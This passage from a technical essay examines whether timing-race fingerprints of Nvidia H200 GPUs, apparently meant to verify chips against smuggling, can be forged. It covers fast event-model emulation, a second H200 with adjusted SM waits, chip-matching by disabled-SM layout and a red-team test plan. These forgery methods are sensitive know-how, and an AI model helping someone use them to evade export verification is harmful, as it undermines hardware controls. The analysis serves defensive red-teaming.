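or 15.4 days at the lower speed. Accel-Sim 2.0 would need about 80 to 110 days if the factor of 7.4 carried over. It might not, because most of the GPU sits idle during the race and an idle chip gives the simulator less to do. Counting instructions leads to a similar result, though. If each of the 132 SMs issued one warp instruction every ten cycles, the run would contain 70 billion of them, and Accel-Sim 2.0 would take about 29 days.

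A decoy has about three seconds to respond, but even a simulator 1,000 times as fast as Sim-FA would need a quarter of an hour. Sim-FA in its current form also could not run the fingerprinting function, because its simplifications suit matrix arithmetic.

### What the simulators leave out

The published accuracy figures also look discouraging for a forger. Accel-Sim 2.0 misjudges program running times by an average of 13.5% on the H100 and 8.9% on the newer B200. Huerta and Cruz (2025), in *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores*, rebuilt the older Accel-Sim's model of the SM after working out many of the SM's details from timing experiments. On an RTX A6000 workstation GPU, this reduced the average error over 143 tests from 32.22% to 13.98%, and the worst error from 543% to 62%. Khairy and colleagues had reported an average error of 15% for the same older simulator on the chips and programs they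 used, which suggests that a simulator tuned to one set of chips can do much worse on another.

But these are errors in total running time, which a forger doesn't need to know, because the decoy can hold a finished answer and send it when a genuine chip would have replied. Only the order in which the SMs reach the counter matters, and that order may still be correct if the emulator makes every SM 10% too slow. Most of the simulators' errors probably come from arithmetic units and memory traffic that the race hardly uses.

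A bigger problem for the forger is that these simulators describe a typical chip. In Sim-FA, a request to the L2 cache takes 258 cycles if the data is in the near half of the cache and 414 if it is in the far half. Sim-FA uses those two numbers for all the distances on the chip and for every H800. A perfect simulation of a typical H200 would produce only the part of the answer that all H200s share, which a forger can already get from a few other H200s.

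To imitate one particular chip, the forger has to put that chip's own delays into the model. No published simulator does this, because GPU designers have no use for it.

### Schemes that rely on slow simulation

Some security schemes, such as Rührmair's SIMPL systems described earlier, deliberately depend on a chip being faster than any simulation of it. In 2009, Beckmann and Potkonjak proposed a similar object called a public PUF. They made the circuit's delays public but designed the circuit so that an attacker would take far too long to work out a response from those delays.

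Majzoobi, Elnably and Koushanfar applied the idea to existing hardware in *FPGA Time-Bounded Unclonable Authentication* (2010). An FPGA is a chip with circuits that its owner can rewire after purchase. The researchers used this flexibility to have the chip measure its own internal delays. Someone who has the measurements can calculate the right response, but the genuine chip must respond in less time than the calculation takes.

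With an accurate but slow emulator of each chip, a verifier would not need to enrol thousands of seeds before the sale. It could send the chip a new seed at any time, record the answer, and spend the following days calculating the expected fingerprint to compare with it. The verifier would never run out of seeds, and there would be no stored list for anyone to steal. It would need to keep each chip's measured delays secret only if a fast emulator also existed.

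In all three schemes, the designer chooses the circuit and can pick one with no obvious shortcut. The claim that simulation is too slow has to hold for the fastest simulation anyone can devise, on any hardware an attacker can buy. Showing that a general-purpose simulator is slow is weak evidence for this claim, because such a simulator calculates everything the chip does, while an attacker needs only the response.

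### A small model of the race

A GPU fingerprint's response lists the order in which the SMs reach a counter. A forger can therefore ignore the arithmetic units, most of the memory and nearly all of the 5.3 billion cycles, and calculate only the time at which each SM reaches the counter. The argument that follows is reasoning from Tee and Happel's printed code, as nobody has published or tested such an emulator.

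Programs that jump from one event to the next are common in the study of queues and networks. For the race, each event is one SM's request for the counter. The model needs the time b at which the SM begins the round, its wait w, the travel time u to the cache and the travel time v back. The request then arrives at time

a = b + w + u

If the cache needs a time g for each increment and began the previous one at time s′, it begins this one at

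s = max(a, s′ + g)

and the SM can start its next round at

b′ = s + v

The SM gets back the number of requests the cache has already served. At each synchronization point, the model sets every SM's starting time to that of the slowest. The seed and the public code determine the waits, so only u, v and g have to come from measurements.

With 1,000 rounds per run, as in the earlier examples, the model has 132,000 requests to process. One ordinary processor core could plausibly handle ten million steps this simple per second, so it would finish in 13 milliseconds, about 70 million times faster than Sim-FA. The true number of rounds may be much higher, but even 100,000 rounds would take 1.3 seconds, less than half the time available.

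If this is right, the slowness of GPU simulators doesn't protect the verifier, and the scheme depends entirely on how accurately a forger can model the race. Published work on faster GPU models suggests where a forger's model could be inaccurate. *Microbenchmark-Driven Analytical Performance Modeling Across Modern GPU Architectures* (2026) describes formulas that predict a program's speed from a few measurements. They take very little computation but are less accurate when a program's path through its code is irregular. Zhou and colleagues built a fast set of formulas alongside their simulator and found that it underestimated memory traffic on some long calculations. They attribute this to timing differences between SMs, which change the order in which requests arrive, and say no fixed formula can capture that order.

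An event model does not have this limitation because it simulates the race request by request, but it can still leave out something that matters. When Zhou and colleagues removed a unit that merges duplicate requests on their way to the L2 cache from their simulator, the average error on an AI calculation called FlashAttention-3 rose from 5.7% to 16.8%. A simpler rule for spreading data across the cache raised it to 64.3%. Their model does well with far less detail than Accel-Sim only because it includes the details that matter for accuracy.

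Several parts of Sim-FA are stand-ins for mechanisms Nvidia has not disclosed, and its developers adjusted these stand-ins until the results matched an H800. Khairy and colleagues automated a similar procedure for settings they could not measure directly. Their tuner simulates every combination and keeps the one that best matches the real chip. A forger could tune an event model against the target's fingerprints in the same way. At 13 milliseconds a run, a single core could try more than six million settings in a day.

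### How many numbers describe one chip

The travel times are the most important thing to measure. The best published measurements come from *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, in which Alpay and Başaran timed how long each of an L40's 142 SMs takes to read from the L2 cache at 256 different addresses. Each SM ran a single thread, which started a new read only after the previous one had returned, and the SMs ran one at a time so that they could not interfere with each other.

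The reads took between 222 and 339 clock cycles, depending on the SM and the address. When Alpay and Başaran repeated a measurement, the result typically changed by less than a hundredth of a cycle. The whole map has 142 × 256 = 36,352 values, but a short formula reproduces most of it:

L(SM, address) = μ + a(SM) + b(address) + c × u(SM) × v(address)

Here μ is the overall average, a is how much slower or faster than average an SM is, and b is the same for an address. (These letters are unrelated to the times in the event model.) These terms account for 87% of the variation. The last term multiplies one more number for the SM by one more for the address, which raises the share to 98%. The formula has 2 × 142 + 2 × 256 + 2 = 798 numbers in total. On an RTX 5090, it accounts for 99% of the variation.

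The remaining 2% corresponds to an error of about 2.7 cycles, based on the spread that Alpay and Başaran report for the simpler formula. For comparison, the averages for individual SMs on two L40s differed by 12.4 cycles (one standard deviation), after subtracting the small difference in overall speed. A forger therefore can't use one L40's map for another. But a forger who has the target chip can measure its map and compress it into 798 numbers, with only about a fifth of the error from using the other chip's map.

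In a race with random waits, the number of results that come out in the wrong order should grow roughly in proportion to the timing error. Suppose the 12.4 cycles correspond to the distance of 500 between two GPUs in the invented figures used earlier. An emulator with an error of 2.7 cycles would then be at a distance of about 128 from the target's record, including the noise in the record, and would pass even the strict limit of 150.

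Tee and Happel's race makes the forger's job easier still, because it uses a single counter at a single address. The forger needs only 132 numbers, one travel time per SM to that address, and can measure them directly without a formula. A verifier might try to prevent this by moving the counter to a different address in every round. If an H200's map is as regular as the L40's, moving the counter would increase the forger's file from 132 numbers to several hundred and improve security very little.

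### Load, queues and the limits of the L40 data

Alpay and Başaran also trained a classifier on data from an idle L40 to identify which SM it was running on from 32 reading times. When the L40 was under full load, the classifier named the right SM only 8.5% of the time. This seems to favour the verifier, because a forger who measured the chip while it was idle might have the wrong numbers during a race.

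However, the average for each SM drifted by at most 0.08 cycles over an hour at full load, and the loaded map had a correlation of 1.000 with the idle one. Only the finer pattern across individual addresses shifted. The classifier is sensitive to such shifts because it has to tell apart 142 SMs whose averages all lie within 57 cycles, about 0.4 cycles apart on average. An error of one cycle can make it pick the wrong SM, but would matter in a race only when two requests arrived within about a cycle of each other. Training on data from the loaded chip brought the accuracy back to 91.4%, and a smuggler can take the measurements during a race from the start.

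A more serious gap is that the SMs in this experiment took turns, so the map contains travel times through an otherwise idle chip and doesn't show what happens when several requests compete. Pan and colleagues found one such effect on the H100. When SMs in the same group of neighbours ask for the same data at about the same time, the chip merges up to four of their reads into a single request. Tiny differences in timing determine which reads it merges, so the traffic to the L2 cache varies even between identical runs. They report this for reads, and a tester would have to find out whether Hopper chips do anything comparable with atomic additions.

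The queue's effect depends on how long the random waits are, which the printed code does not include. If the waits spread the 132 requests evenly over 10 microseconds, or 18,300 cycles, and the cache handles one increment every two cycles, the counter would be busy for 264 cycles in each round, or 1.4% of the time. Only about two of the 132 requests would find it occupied, so a model without a queue would predict nearly every result correctly. If the waits spread the requests over half a microsecond, the counter would be busy 29% of the time and the queue would affect many of the results.

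So a designer could make emulation harder by shortening the waits. But the seed would then have less influence on the order, and a crowded queue may be less repeatable on the genuine chip, which would force the verifier to accept larger distances. Tee and Happel tuned their function for a strong and repeatable fingerprint, which may have favoured settings in which the race is simple enough to emulate.

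The evidence for compact maps comes from two L40s and one RTX 5090, and it covers the full set of addresses on only one chip of each model. An H200 has a different layout, with its L2 cache in two halves. According to earlier measurements that Alpay and Başaran cite, the main differences on the A100 and H100 appear when a request crosses from one half to the other, while the average is nearly the same for every SM. Averages matter little when there is only one counter, because each SM then has one fixed route to it. But nobody has published maps for two H200s, so we don't know how much they differ or how precise a forger would need to be.

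### Genuinity, and the attacker who did not simulate

An argument very similar to "no simulator is fast enough" has failed to convince security researchers before. In *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems* (2003), Rick Kennell and Leah Jamieson of Purdue University claimed that a server could check over a network that a remote computer was a real machine running an unmodified operating system, even if the computer had no secret key or special hardware.

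The server sent the computer a program that calculated a checksum over the operating system's core, reading the memory in a pseudorandom order. The program also mixed side effects of the processor's activity into the checksum, including one from the translation lookaside buffer, a small table where the processor keeps recently used memory addresses. Which addresses are in the table depends on what the processor has just done. An attacker simulating the processor would have to track these side effects at every step, and Kennell and Jamieson argued that this would make the simulation too slow to meet the server's deadline.

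Umesh Shankar, Monica Chew and Doug Tygar replied in 2004 with *Side Effects Are Not Sufficient to Authenticate Software*. They ran modified software on a real processor, which produced the genuine side effects at full speed, so they had no need to simulate the chip. Their version of the checksum program supplied the original contents wherever the program would have read something they had altered. They called this a substitution attack and reported that it succeeded. They also argued that schemes of this type were impractical and unlikely to succeed without trusted hardware.

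Kennell and Jamieson disputed the attack in a technical report that same year, *An Analysis of Proposed Attacks against Genuinity Tests*. Whoever was right about that system, the exchange exposed a gap in the original argument, which relied on simulation being slow. An attacker can avoid simulation by buying a real processor of the right model.

### Borrowing another H200

The same gap exists for GPU fingerprints. A smuggler can leave one H200 at the permitted site and use it to emulate another. Without changes, the remaining chip would produce its own fingerprint, which wouldn't match the other chip's. But the smuggler controls the program and can change how long each SM waits before it joins the race.

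Suppose requests from SM 7 take 8 cycles longer to reach the counter on the smuggled chip than on the chip left behind. The smuggler adds 8 cycles to that SM's wait in every round. Where the smuggled chip is faster, the smuggler shortens the wait. With one correction for each of the 132 SMs, all the requests should arrive as they would have on the smuggled chip. The second H200 runs the race in real time, so the answer is ready on schedule.

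In this attack, the forger applies the corrections before the race instead of correcting another chip's answers afterwards. If an SM arrives a little later and has to queue behind another one, the real cache produces that delay and all its effects on later rounds. The forger therefore doesn't need to model the queue, which is the hardest part of the event model to get right.

The corrections have to be precise to within a few cycles, each lasting about half a nanosecond. Nvidia's hardware seems to allow this. Huerta and Cruz found that the compiler attaches a small number to every instruction, which sets how many cycles the SM waits before issuing the next instruction from the same warp. Third-party tools let a programmer edit these numbers by hand. Huerta and Cruz studied chips two and three generations older than Blackwell, but they expect their findings to apply to other Nvidia chips.

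The smuggler can also reassign the SMs. The fingerprint is a list of numbers in a fixed order, so SM 40 on the second chip can stand in for SM 7 on the first if its route to the counter is a closer match than that of the second chip's own SM 7. Someone with a thousand H200s can leave behind the one that most resembles the smuggled chip.

How closely two chips can resemble each other depends on what makes chips differ. Alpay and Başaran think the L40's map probably reflects both manufacturing variation and which SMs Nvidia has switched off. Two of the 144 SMs on the L40's die are switched off, and there are only 10,296 ways to choose them. If that choice accounted for most of the map, each chip in a group of 100,000 L40s would have, on average, about nine others with nearly the same fingerprint. Hopper dies also have 144 SMs, but an H200 has 12 switched off, which allows far more combinations.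 A tester should still find out how much of the fingerprint comes from the layout of active SMs, because a forger can copy a layout by choosing the right chip, and a GPU's layout doesn't change from one seed to the next.

Adjusted waits cannot copy every timing effect of the smuggled chip. If two SMs share wiring on that chip but not on the second one, they will delay each other only on the smuggled chip, and the smuggler could not easily imitate this bottleneck. An SM's delay might also depend on which of its threads takes part in the round, but the smuggler could measure a separate correction for each thread. Testing whether such effects are large enough to keep the forgery outside θ would require only two rented H200s.

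### Fingerprints that software can copy exactly

Some other methods called GPU fingerprinting would offer no protection here, because they identify only the type of chip. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) studied how customers of AI services could check that a provider is not using a cheaper GPU than the one they paid for. They found that an AI model's numerical outputs reveal the type of GPU. When they knew the AI model and could run it themselves, they distinguished between GPU types with 83.9% to 100% accuracy.

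The differences come from rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the computer rounds to a whole number after every step. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 first gives 101, and adding 0.5 then gives 102. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 1, and adding 100.4 then gives 101. Different types of GPU, and different software on the same GPU, split up long sums differently, so their outputs differ slightly.

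Rounding follows fixed rules, so two GPUs that apply the same rules in the same order get exactly the same result. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti, two products of the same generation, because the two GPUs' calculations fell into the same class. Two H200s running the same software would be even harder to tell apart. Anyone who knows the order of the additions and the rounding rules can reproduce the outputs exactly on any computer, without measuring a chip. This might take longer than on the real GPU, so a deadline could still make the forgery difficult for a cheap decoy, but a single genuine H200 could produce the responses expected from all the others.

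A race fingerprint is harder to copy than a rounding fingerprint because no specification contains it, so a forger has to measure the individual chip. However, a verifier can't demand a perfect match from a race fingerprint, as it can from a rounding fingerprint.

### An emulation test

Two emulators are worth building first, an event model in software and a second H200 with adjusted waits. Both need the same measurements from the target, so one experiment can cover them:

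1. The tester runs the official function on the target H200 with several hundred new seeds, repeats each seed eight times as in enrolment, and sets these records aside.
2. On the same chip, the tester runs an edited version of the race with chosen waits, and works out how long each SM's requests take to reach the counter. The other SMs should be racing at the same time, so that the measurements reflect the conditions of a real run.
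3. The tester enters these times into the event model, and uses them to calculate the corrections for the second H200.
4. Someone else then releases the seeds one at a time. Each emulator produces a fingerprint, and the tester records its distance from the closest of the eight enrolled runs and the time it took.
5. The tester repeats the fourth step with the event model set to the average of several H200s, and with the second H200 uncorrected.

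The main result is the share of forgeries that arrive before the deadline and fall within θ, which is set from the target's own repeated runs. The last step shows how much the measurements contributed. If the emulators do no better with the target's own travel times than without them, either the measurements are poor or the fingerprint depends on something other than travel times.

The positions of the errors would help tell these apart. In the event model, errors that are rare just after a synchronization point and then accumulate would suggest that the travel times are slightly off. Errors concentrated in rounds where many SMs arrive together would suggest that the queue is the cause. If the second H200 is correct in those crowded rounds and the event model is not, the queue probably behaves alike on all H200s, and the forger can rely on the hardware to reproduce it. If both are wrong,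 the queue itself may differ from chip to chip, and the designer could build a stronger function around crowded rounds.

An emulator that is accurate but too slow to answer in time should count as a near success for the forger. Its makers can rewrite it, run it on a faster processor or leave out details that don't matter, and the 7.4-fold gain from Accel-Sim 2.0 to Sim-FA came from choices of that kind. An emulator that is fast but inaccurate is harder to interpret, because fixing it might take an afternoon of better measurements or might require knowledge that only Nvidia has.

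## What knowledge of the chip's internal design changes

Tee and Happel developed their function by trial and error because they had no description of the H200's circuits, and they write that proprietary knowledge of GPUs' internal design would greatly help red-teaming. A failed forgery attempt made without that knowledge is weak evidence that the fingerprint can't be faked, because someone who knows more about the chip might succeed.

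The lack of documentation hurts the verifier more than the forger. A forger can guess how the chip works, build an imitation and compare its responses with the genuine chip's, and needs only one guess to be right. The verifier has to rule out every such guess.

Even full documentation of the chip would not settle whether its fingerprint can be faked. The designers of the arbiter PUF knew every part of their circuit, and attackers still learned to predict its responses from 65 numbers. But a verifier who knew the design could work out how fast the function can possibly run, why two chips differ, and whether the differences will last.

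### What Nvidia does not publish

An SM's request for the counter has to cross a network inside the chip. In *Uncovering Real GPU NoC Characteristics*, Jin, Rocca and colleagues (2024) worked out much of this network on three generations of Nvidia GPUs by timing single reads from each SM to each part of the L2 cache. On the V100, the oldest of the three, reads from one SM took 175 to 248 clock cycles, depending on which part held the data. Two SMs from the same cluster had almost identical lists of times, with a correlation of 0.998, while two from different clusters had a correlation of −0.365. The times alone therefore give a good idea of which SMs sit together.

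On the H100, Jin and colleagues found groups of four or six SMs that behave alike within a larger cluster. Nvidia's documentation does not mention them, and the researchers say that nobody has confirmed the groups exist. When all six SMs in a group write at once, together they get only about 4.6 times the throughput of one SM, so they seem to share a connection that can fill up.

A defender who knew the chip's wiring could calculate the shortest possible trip from each SM to the counter. An attacker who knew it could add the shared connections to an event model, making it more accurate in rounds where neighbouring SMs delay each other.

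Much less is public about how the chip handles atomic additions, since these studies mostly time reads. Nvidia says that each half of the H100's L2 cache keeps data for the SMs attached to it, and Jin and colleagues found that read times on the H100 hardly depend on the half. A counter can't work that way, because two SMs could receive the same number if each half incremented its own copy. Some SMs' additions presumably have to cross the chip, so a map of read times may be wrong for the race. Anyone with an H200 can measure how long the additions take. It is harder to find out which of two requests arriving in the same cycle goes first, or whether the cache ever combines additions. An attacker who knew these rules could get the crowded rounds right, where an event model is weakest.

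A defender who knew how long the cache needs for each addition could prove a minimum run time. For the present function this would be nearly useless. If the cache handles one addition every two cycles, 1,000 rounds of 132 additions take at least

1,000 × 132 × 2 = 264,000 cycles ≈ 0.14 ms at 1.83 GHz

while the function runs for 2.9 seconds. Warm-up, waits and synchronization take up the rest, and the proof would not limit how much of that a prover can cut. The minimum would matter only for a race without waits, whose length depends on the cache's speed.

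### Disabled SMs and hidden settings

Nvidia switches off 12 SMs on each H200 and does not publish which ones on a given chip. SMs come in pairs that share a connection. Jin and colleagues list 132 active SMs and 66 active pairs for the H100, which suggests that Nvidia switches off whole pairs. If so, the 6 pairs switched off on an H200 could be any of about 156 million combinations out of 72 pairs. An L40 has two SMs off, so the same rule would leave only 72 possible layouts.

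The number of patterns that matter for security may be much smaller if the timing depends mainly on how many pairs are disabled in each of the chip's eight clusters. There are only 1,716 ways to spread six disabled pairs over eight clusters, so in a group of 100,000 GPUs, about 58 would share each pattern on average. A smuggler with a few thousand H200s could probably find a good match for almost any GPU in that group.

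With Nvidia's list of disabled SMs for each chip, a defender could compare GPUs that have the same layout and see how much they still differ. The remaining differences would come from the transistors and wires themselves. Other chips may share a GPU's layout, but these differences are harder to copy by choosing a similar chip. Unlike the layout, they may also change as the transistors wear.

Attackers can already get some information about a GPU's layout from a tool that reads its internal state directly. Bakita and Anderson (2025) use this tool in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*. According to their software's page, *Artifact Evaluation for “Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems”*, the tool now shows which SMs belong to which cluster.

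An attacker who could also change a chip's layout would not have to search for a match. A thread on Nvidia's developer forum (*Does GPC/TPC support Power Gating Switch in the GPU?*) describes a setting that lets users switch off groups of SMs on Thor, an Nvidia chip for embedded systems. Switching off SMs on an H200 would not make it match another H200, because it would have fewer than 132 SMs left. The attacker would also have to switch on disabled SMs, some of which may be defective. No public method for doing this on an H200 is known.

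Firmware and clock settings are the other large unknown. Nvidia signs the firmware, and the GPU checks the signature before running it, so an owner can't simply install a modified version. But the owner can reach many of the chip's control registers, the small memory locations that hold its settings. Gu and colleagues read the whole register area of an H100, about 4.2 million locations. In normal mode, about 333,000 of them (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error code. With Confidential Computing on, only 1,042 did. Nvidia doesn't publicly document what each register does.

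Some of these registers may control clocks or voltages. If so, an attacker could speed up only part of the chip, or bring one H200's timing closer to another's. A defender with the full list could calculate the largest possible gain from overclocking and set the deadline accordingly. The verifier could also require Confidential Computing to stay on, but it would confirm this through a report signed with the chip's key, and the fingerprint was meant to avoid relying on that key.

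Firmware also affects stability. Nvidia typically bundles new firmware with its driver releases, and nobody has reported whether an update changes a fingerprint. If an update changed how the GPU sets its clocks, every enrolled response could become useless at once, even if no chips had been smuggled.

### How long the secrets last

Outsiders learn some of Nvidia's secrets quickly and others very slowly. Programmers write in Nvidia's CUDA language or in an intermediate language called PTX. Nvidia's assembler turns this into the binary instructions that the chip executes, and chooses their registers and order. To write SAGE's checksum by hand, Ivanov and colleagues had to work out the binary format and build their own code generator.

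In 2025, Bakita and Anderson complained that "even instruction encodings are secret". In September 2026, *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* described 975 instruction forms for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The work started from public text and used Nvidia's disassembler to check the result. A forger needs this kind of knowledge to adjust an SM's waiting time by a few cycles, and a verifier can no longer assume it is scarce.

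Measurements of speed appear even sooner. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture with Microbenchmarks* (Jarmusch, Graddon and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compares an RTX 5080 with an H100, using small test programs for latency, throughput, caches and scheduling. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025), which followed five months later, compares the B200 with the H200 generation, and its test programs are open source. Such studies describe a typical chip, not the differences between individual GPUs.

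Bakita and Anderson found hardware features that Nvidia does not document and used them to build a tool that confines a program to chosen pairs of SMs without changing the program. They also found that one of Nvidia's own sharing features, when set to give two programs half of the GPU each, could assign both to the same half.

Much less is publicly known about the security processors. In *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), researchers modified Nvidia's kernel module, the one component with public source code, and observed what it sent to the GPU. For the parts they could not test, they offered what they call well-reasoned speculation. For example, they could not determine which of two processors prepares the attestation report, because Nvidia's patents name one and a talk by Nvidia staff names the other.

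The 2026 study by Gu and colleagues could not settle the question either, although it drew on much more evidence. The researchers identified 1,588 types of command with the help of codes from an Nvidia developer kit, and learned the processors' starting order from an Nvidia engineer's public forum post.

These examples suggest that outsiders can work out the parts of a chip's design that affect a program's timing within a few years, while firmware that programs can't observe stays obscure for longer. This puts the verifier at a disadvantage, because the race depends entirely on timing and the prover has a chip to measure. Jin and colleagues say they have not fully reverse-engineered the H100's network or memory, but a forger only needs an account accurate enough to stay within θ.

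### Who may know more than the verifier

Nvidia knows more about the H200 than anyone else, so the verifier has the best information available if Nvidia runs the checks itself, as it does with Fleet Intelligence. If a government agency runs them without Nvidia's help, some of its opponents may know the chip better than the agency does. Many people could have useful documents, including current and former Nvidia engineers and staff at the factory that makes the chips. One of them could sell a description of the cache or take it to a new job.

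A stolen description of the L2 cache could help a smuggler forge the fingerprint of every H200, whereas a stolen device key lets them impersonate only one GPU. Nvidia can't change the cache in chips it has already sold.

A state with a good laboratory may not need an insider to learn the H200's design. It can take a spare H200 apart layer by layer and photograph the circuits. Opening the package will probably ruin the GPU, but the laboratory can use any H200 and can destroy several. Jin and colleagues used a photograph of the V100's die to sketch where its SMs and cache sit. The L40 study had no such photograph, so its map could not be confirmed against the physical layout.

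A laboratory that has photographed one chip would still have to time the chip it wants to imitate, because the photographs do not show how fast another chip's transistors switch. But it would know which delays to measure, so a red team that works only from public papers could miss an attack that the laboratory would find.

### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

The linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should still be safe if it fell into enemy hands. Cryptographers have since generalized this into Kerckhoffs's principle, that only the key should have to be secret. Users can replace a key in seconds, but a design takes years to replace and too many people know it for it to stay secret. Publishing a design also exposes its mistakes sooner, as happened with the interpose PUF.

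There is still a reasonable case for secrecy. Nobody has proved that a GPU fingerprint is hard to forge, so every obstacle helps, and a smuggler has to overcome it before the chip becomes obsolete. If outsiders need three years to work out how the cache serves atomic additions, the verifier gains three years on each generation of chips. Secrecy also adds no burden for the verifier as long as Nvidia already keeps its designs from competitors.

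The verifier can't tell when this protection has ended, because a smuggler who has understood the cache will not reveal that they have, and the forged responses will look just like good ones. Nvidia's secrecy also keeps honest researchers from finding the weakness first. It is therefore safer to assume that the secrecy only delays an attack, for an unknown time, and to judge the scheme by how it would do against an attacker with full documentation.

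Kerckhoffs's rule also only partly applies to fingerprints. In a cipher, the enemy has the machine but not the key. The closest thing to a key in a fingerprint is the chip's physical variation, which the prover can measure because it has the chip. The verifier can keep only unsent seeds and unused fingerprinting functions secret from the prover.

### Holding many functions

Tee and Happel plan to use many fingerprinting functions and assume that an adversary is unlikely to break all of them. Their first function is public, so this plan would add some secrecy to a scheme that began with none.

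If an adversary has a 20% chance of breaking each function, and breaking one does not change the chance of breaking the others, the chance of breaking all n functions is 0.2ⁿ. That is less than 1% for three functions and about one in ten million for ten.

One unbroken function is enough to catch the decoy eventually. If the verifier picks one of ten functions at random every week and the adversary has broken nine, the decoy passes all n checks with probability 0.9ⁿ. That is 6% after half a year and 0.4% after a year.

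Now suppose that there is a 10% chance of a weakness that all the functions share. If it exists, the adversary breaks every function. If not, the adversary breaks each one independently with a probability of 11.1%, which keeps the overall chance for a single function at 20%. The chance of breaking all of them is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111ⁿ

| Number of functions | All broken, independent | All broken, with a shared weakness |
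| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10.0% |

Adding more functions after the second hardly helps. To lower the remaining 10%, a designer would have to find functions that do not share the weakness.

The numbers are invented, but the functions seem likely to share weaknesses. If all ten race for a counter in the L2 cache, they would depend on the same 132 travel times, so a forger who had measured those times for one function could use them for the rest. Overclocking could speed up all ten, and a thief who copied the verifier's database would have the answers to all of them.

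The functions should therefore depend on different parts of the GPU. One might use the memory chips and another the circuits that do arithmetic. Tee and Happel cite a 2020 design that identifies GPUs by the errors they make. But a designer who doesn't know what causes the variation can't be sure that two functions depend on different parts. Nvidia could check this against its circuit diagrams. An outsider could forge one function and see whether the measurements used for that forgery also help to forge another.

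### Functions that the prover has never seen

A hidden function would work well against a decoy that relies on a model trained on old answers, because the model has no answers from the new code to learn from and the deadline is three seconds. A decoy that uses a second H200 with adjusted waits has a better chance, because the same corrections might work for a program it has never seen, as long as the program depends on the same delays.

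The surprise also works only once, because the prover has to receive the code to run it and can then study it on the genuine chip for as long as it likes. If the verifier tries the new function on one company's GPUs in March and another's in April, the first company can warn the second. To prevent this, the verifier would have to send the function to all the chips at about the same time.

Enrolment is the biggest obstacle, because the verifier has no recorded responses for a function invented after the chip was sold. The verifier could accept the first response to the new function and compare later ones with it, but a decoy could use its own H200 from the start and give consistent responses for years.

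The verifier might try to link the new function to an old one by requesting both in the same session, but this works only while the old function is secure. In that case, if the old fingerprint is right and both answers arrive on time, the new one probably came from the genuine chip too. However, the verifier wanted a new function in case the old one was broken, and a prover who has broken it can forge the old answer and supply a false record for the new function.

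It is more reliable to write the hidden functions before the sale, run them on every chip, and keep the results in reserve. For five functions with 200 seeds each and eight runs per seed, that takes

5 × 200 × 8 × 2.9 s = 23,200 s ≈ 6.4 hours

per GPU, on top of the 11.8 hours for daily checks with the public function. For 100,000 GPUs, the extra time comes to about 640,000 GPU-hours, and some of the reserve may never see use.

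The functions then have to stay secret while they run on 100,000 machines in a factory or warehouse. Confidential Computing could help at this stage because it encrypts the programs sent to the GPU. The chip's key is less of a worry before the sale, since no smuggler has had the chip yet. But the verifier would first have to test whether a GPU gives the same fingerprint with Confidential Computing on and off.

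The verifier can add functions after the sale in two ways. It can send an inspector to every data centre to enrol the chips again, or it can use a slow but accurate emulator of each chip to calculate the responses to a new function. Nobody has such an emulator for an H200, and the documents that would help the verifier build one could also help an attacker build a faster one.

### Giving testers access to the design

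A red team should know at least as much about the chip as the strongest attacker the scheme is meant to stop. The most direct way to achieve this is for Nvidia's own engineers to attack the function. They have the circuit diagrams and can ask the people who designed the cache. They could probably tell within weeks whether an attack is worth trying, while outsiders would need years. But Nvidia sells GPUs to the owners the scheme would police, and a weak fingerprint might help it avoid conflict with those customers. If its engineers reported that they had found no attack, nobody else could judge how hard they had tried.

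Independent testers could see the documents under a confidentiality agreement. If they forge a fingerprint, the verifier can confirm it by sending new seeds and checking the answers, without knowing how they did it. If they fail, everyone else learns less, because the testers could not publish which facts they had used. Each additional tester might also leak the documents, so Nvidia may want to keep the group small. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia before publishing them, which shows that outside researchers and the company can handle sensitive results together. In that case, though, the researchers were giving information to Nvidia rather than receiving it.

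The verifier could ask Nvidia for much less than the full documentation. It would help a great deal to know how long the cache takes for each atomic addition and how it breaks ties, which SMs are disabled on each enrolled chip, and which registers and firmware settings affect the clocks. Nvidia could probably answer these questions without giving a competitor much to copy.

Nvidia could also provide a simulation model that testers can run but not read. Testers could change the delays of individual SMs in the model and see how the fingerprint responds, which is difficult on a real chip. The model would have to reproduce the queue in front of the counter faithfully, and testers would need real H200s to check that it does. Graviton, an early proposal to protect data on GPUs, had no such check. Gu and colleagues note that it needed changes to Nvidia's hardware that its researchers could not make,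 so they could evaluate it only by emulation.

An open design would let anyone look for attacks, including people Nvidia would never invite. Researchers could build a fingerprinting function on a chip with public circuit diagrams and test whether knowing the full design lets someone forge the fingerprint. A successful forgery would be a strong warning about similar functions on the H200, but a failure to forge it might not apply to Nvidia's cache.

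For future chips, Nvidia could publish only the design of the part that produces the fingerprint. The timing circuits that Li and colleagues proposed in 2015 were a small addition of this kind, separate from the rest of the GPU. Testers could then examine the whole fingerprint mechanism while Nvidia kept the rest of the design secret. This would not help with H200s already in use, and the verifier would have to trust that the published circuit is the one in the chip.

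## Running the red team in rounds

Tee and Happel expect that finding out whether their function is safe will take several rounds of attack and repair, but they do not describe how to run a round. Somebody has to decide what the testers may do, who judges the results and when the testing can stop. Most of this should be settled before the first attack, because once there is a result, the designer and the testers will each have a reason to prefer particular rules.

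### A dispute over what counts as a break

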